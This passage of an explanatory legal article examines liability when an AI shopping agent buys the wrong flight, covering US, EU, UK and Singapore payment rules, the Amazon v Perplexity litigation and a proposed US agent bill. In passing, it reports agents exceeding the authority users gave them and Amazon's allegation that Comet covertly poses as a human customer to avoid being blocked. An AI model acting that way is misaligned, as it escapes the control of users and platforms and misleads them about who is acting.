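| Debit card or consumer bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E | The bank probably owes nothing if the traveller supplied the credentials |
| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act, Regulation Z | The payment probably counts as authorised, but the traveller can dispute the purchase |
| Business bank transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The company generally has to honour it if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |
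| Digital currency from a wallet | No established equivalent of Regulation E | The traveller depends on the seller or the agent's provider |

Regulation E limits a consumer's losses when "a person other than the consumer" makes a transfer without actual authority. The limit is $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. But if a consumer gives someone their card or credentials, that person's transfers generally count as authorised, even those the consumer never intended, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised.

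A language model isn't a person, but this doesn't obviously help the traveller. If the agent is only a tool, the traveller made the transfer, and if the company behind the agent made it, the traveller gave that company the credentials. The traveller's best argument may be that they never handed over credentials, because a card network issued the agent a restricted token.

Other lawyers are less certain than Goodwin. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account satisfies Regulation E's authorisation requirements, even when the agent follows its instructions. CBA, a trade group for banks, says consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Banks benefit from that reading, and Goodwin represents many financial technology companies. Still, the rule's wording supports CBA and Goodwin when someone has simply typed their card number into an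 agent.

Credit cards leave more room for a dispute. A charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, cardholders can dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. In the traveller's case, the airline can show that it supplied the ticket the agent ordered. If the traveller wins anyway, the airline usually bears the loss rather than the bank.

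### Claiming from the agent's provider

The traveller's strongest claim may be against the provider, because it received the instruction to book 12 March, but this claim is also the least settled in law. No US payment statute allocates losses between a user and the provider of an agent that exceeds its authority, so Goodwin expects courts to apply general principles case by case. The result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. AP2's signed mandates could serve as such records, though Klungness and colleagues note that courts and regulators have not yet tested them.

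The traveller's case is fairly easy because the date was explicit. Goodwin gives a harder case, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never asked for a longer connection, but could reasonably argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A provider could avoid such disputes by asking users to review the terms before each purchase, but this would make the product less attractive.

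Contracts with Visa require providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. A provider that meets these requirements will probably avoid card network fines, but customers can still sue it for breach of their own contract with it or for exceeding the authority they gave.

There is a good case for stronger consumer protection. Federal law limits a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card to $50, but an agent's misreading of a date can cost the traveller $310. Unlike the traveller, the provider can inspect the model, correct how it handles dates, and spread the cost of rare mistakes across all its customers.

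The main argument against a general right to refunds is that some buyers would abuse it. Goodwin expects people who merely dislike an agent's choice to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery. Sellers would pay for many of these claims, and those with too many disputes can lose their card processing. Making the provider liable only when an agent departs from a recorded instruction would avoid much of this problem. That rule would cover the wrong date but probably not the short connection.

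Platforms with more control over payments can also face more regulation. US states license businesses that move money for others, and Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform may need these licences if it holds wallet keys or can pause and redirect payments. A provider might want those powers to stop a bad purchase. A tool that only carries out payments the user has authorised in advance is less likely to need a licence.

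### Europe's two-factor rule

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The resulting code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and it stops working if either changes. The UK kept similar requirements after leaving the EU.

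These rules are binding, and they work well when the user approves each purchase. The agent fills the basket, and the traveller uses their phone to approve a €310 payment to the airline. But the approval request only has to show the amount and the payee, so the traveller could easily approve the December ticket without seeing its date.

Delegated spending fits these rules less well, because an agent can't supply its owner's fingerprint. The EU's technical standards let payment providers skip the identity check in some cases, including online payments of up to €30 within a cumulative limit, payments to a seller on the payer's trusted list, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Providers can also skip it for larger payments that look low-risk, if their fraud rate is low enough. For a €310 card payment, that rate can't exceed 0.01%.

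Another route is a merchant-initiated payment. The payer authenticates once when making an agreement with a seller, and the seller starts later charges without the payer present. This works for a subscription but is awkward for an agent searching across airlines, because the traveller would need an agreement with an airline before the agent had chosen one.

Who bears the loss from a payment depends on whether the payer authorised it, not just on whether it was authenticated. Under the directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it, and a record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove consent. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, and more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.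 If the provider didn't require strong authentication, the payer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

A traveller who had approved only a €400 limit could argue that this consent didn't cover a December flight. The bank could answer that the traveller consented to payments within the limit, and that the date is a matter for the airline. The bank's argument seems stronger if the limit it received included only an amount and a list of sellers.

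European buyers can also claim a refund of a payment the seller started if the agreement didn't state an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to claim. This could help with an inflated hotel bill but not with a normally priced ticket for the wrong date. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover airline tickets either.

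Some of these rules are changing. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the directive. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority opened the Mills Review in January 2026 to study how AI, including more autonomous agents, could affect retail financial services. The review's call for evidence was a consultation, so it didn't change who bears the loss from an agent's mistake.

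### Singapore's guidance and a case about mistaken trades

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what their agents can access and require human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions such as payments. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it doesn't automatically owe the traveller a refund.

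Singapore also has a binding court decision about automated purchases that went wrong, *Quoine v B2C2*. In 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led its software to trade with a program run by the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. Because the programs had made the contracts, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. It found that the programmer had not known of a mistake that would void the trades.

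By the same reasoning, a traveller who wanted to cancel the December ticket for mistake would probably have to show that someone at the airline knew about the mistake, which is very hard when the booking system is automated. The comparison is imperfect because the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so the programmer's intentions explained what they did. A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, and its developer does not know about the traveller's trip.

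### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the leading test of whether sellers can block agents, as United Airlines said it would. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to include an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In the complaint, as quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleges that Comet "covertly poses as a human customer" by presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser.

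Amazon's main argument was that an agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's. Amazon had a strong precedent. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, an appeals court ruled in 2016 that a company could not keep accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had willingly shared their passwords. A district court accepted Amazon's argument in March 2026 and ordered Comet off Amazon's site, but the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

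Perplexity argued that customers should be free to choose their own shopping assistant. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said that customers' credentials stay on their own devices and accused Amazon of prioritising adverts. On appeal, it added that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools from competition (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of those tools, Buy For Me, lets Amazon customers shop across other brands.

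On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the customer was accessing Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking law. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

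The ruling concerns only a preliminary order and does not establish a general right to shop by agent. The court expressly left other claims open, including ones that could make Perplexity liable for what its assistant does. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one that communicates more directly with a website's servers, could still break the hacking laws. An agent that runs unattended in its provider's data centre may therefore be harder to defend legally than one in the customer's own browser.

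Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August decision, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon has since turned to contract law. The August decision included a footnote preserving Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent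 can't see passwords or payment methods.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for a company that runs a service that places orders, but weaker for software that a customer directs in their own browser, which is roughly how the Ninth Circuit saw Comet.

A contract claim could also shift the legal risk to customers, because they accepted Amazon's conditions. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that if more websites add such conditions, people could face serious legal exposure for visits they didn't know were forbidden. But he also sees merit in letting a site enforce a clearly stated ban on agents. For now, sellers can still use technical measures to block agents.

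### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would limit large platforms' power to exclude agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) later described it as pending there.

The bill would let users appoint an outside agent to shop and manage accounts on a large platform "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to give these agents an interface on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Agent providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them for breaking the rules.

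The U.S. Senate discussion draft that Warner released in June, which may differ from the introduced bill, covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, so a small supplier's licence portal would fall outside it. A platform could set reasonable security standards and turn away agents that repeatedly helped with fraud or whose provider hadn't registered. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why and give the provider time to fix the problem, and the provider could appeal.

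Comet in its present form might not benefit from the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a customer's browser and appear to the platform as the customer. Instead, it would create a separate way for registered agents to access platforms. That would meet Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves, but it would also take away much of Amazon's freedom to refuse them.

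Under the draft bill, agents would also have duties to their users that a contract couldn't waive. They would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep records the user can see. Buying a ticket for 3 December instead of 12 March looks like a breach of the first duty, but the bill doesn't specify who would have to refund the $310. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses from unauthorised actions. The trade commission could penalise a provider without the traveller recovering any money.

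### NIST's work on agent identity

In a February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on identifying agents. NIST asked how an agent should prove its identity, how an organisation should grant and limit the agent's authority, and how logs can link the agent's actions to the person responsible.

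NIST accepted comments on the paper's possible demonstration project until 2 April 2026. The paper is a request for views, so it is neither a standard nor a binding rule. It mainly covers agents that organisations use internally, so it is more relevant to a company renewing its software than to a traveller buying a ticket.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would require NIST, within 180 days of the Act becoming law, to identify or publish standards for verifying an agent's identity, limiting and revoking its permission, and recording what it does. Records kept under such standards could prove that the traveller had authorised a flight on 12 March and not 3 December, if the permission included the date.
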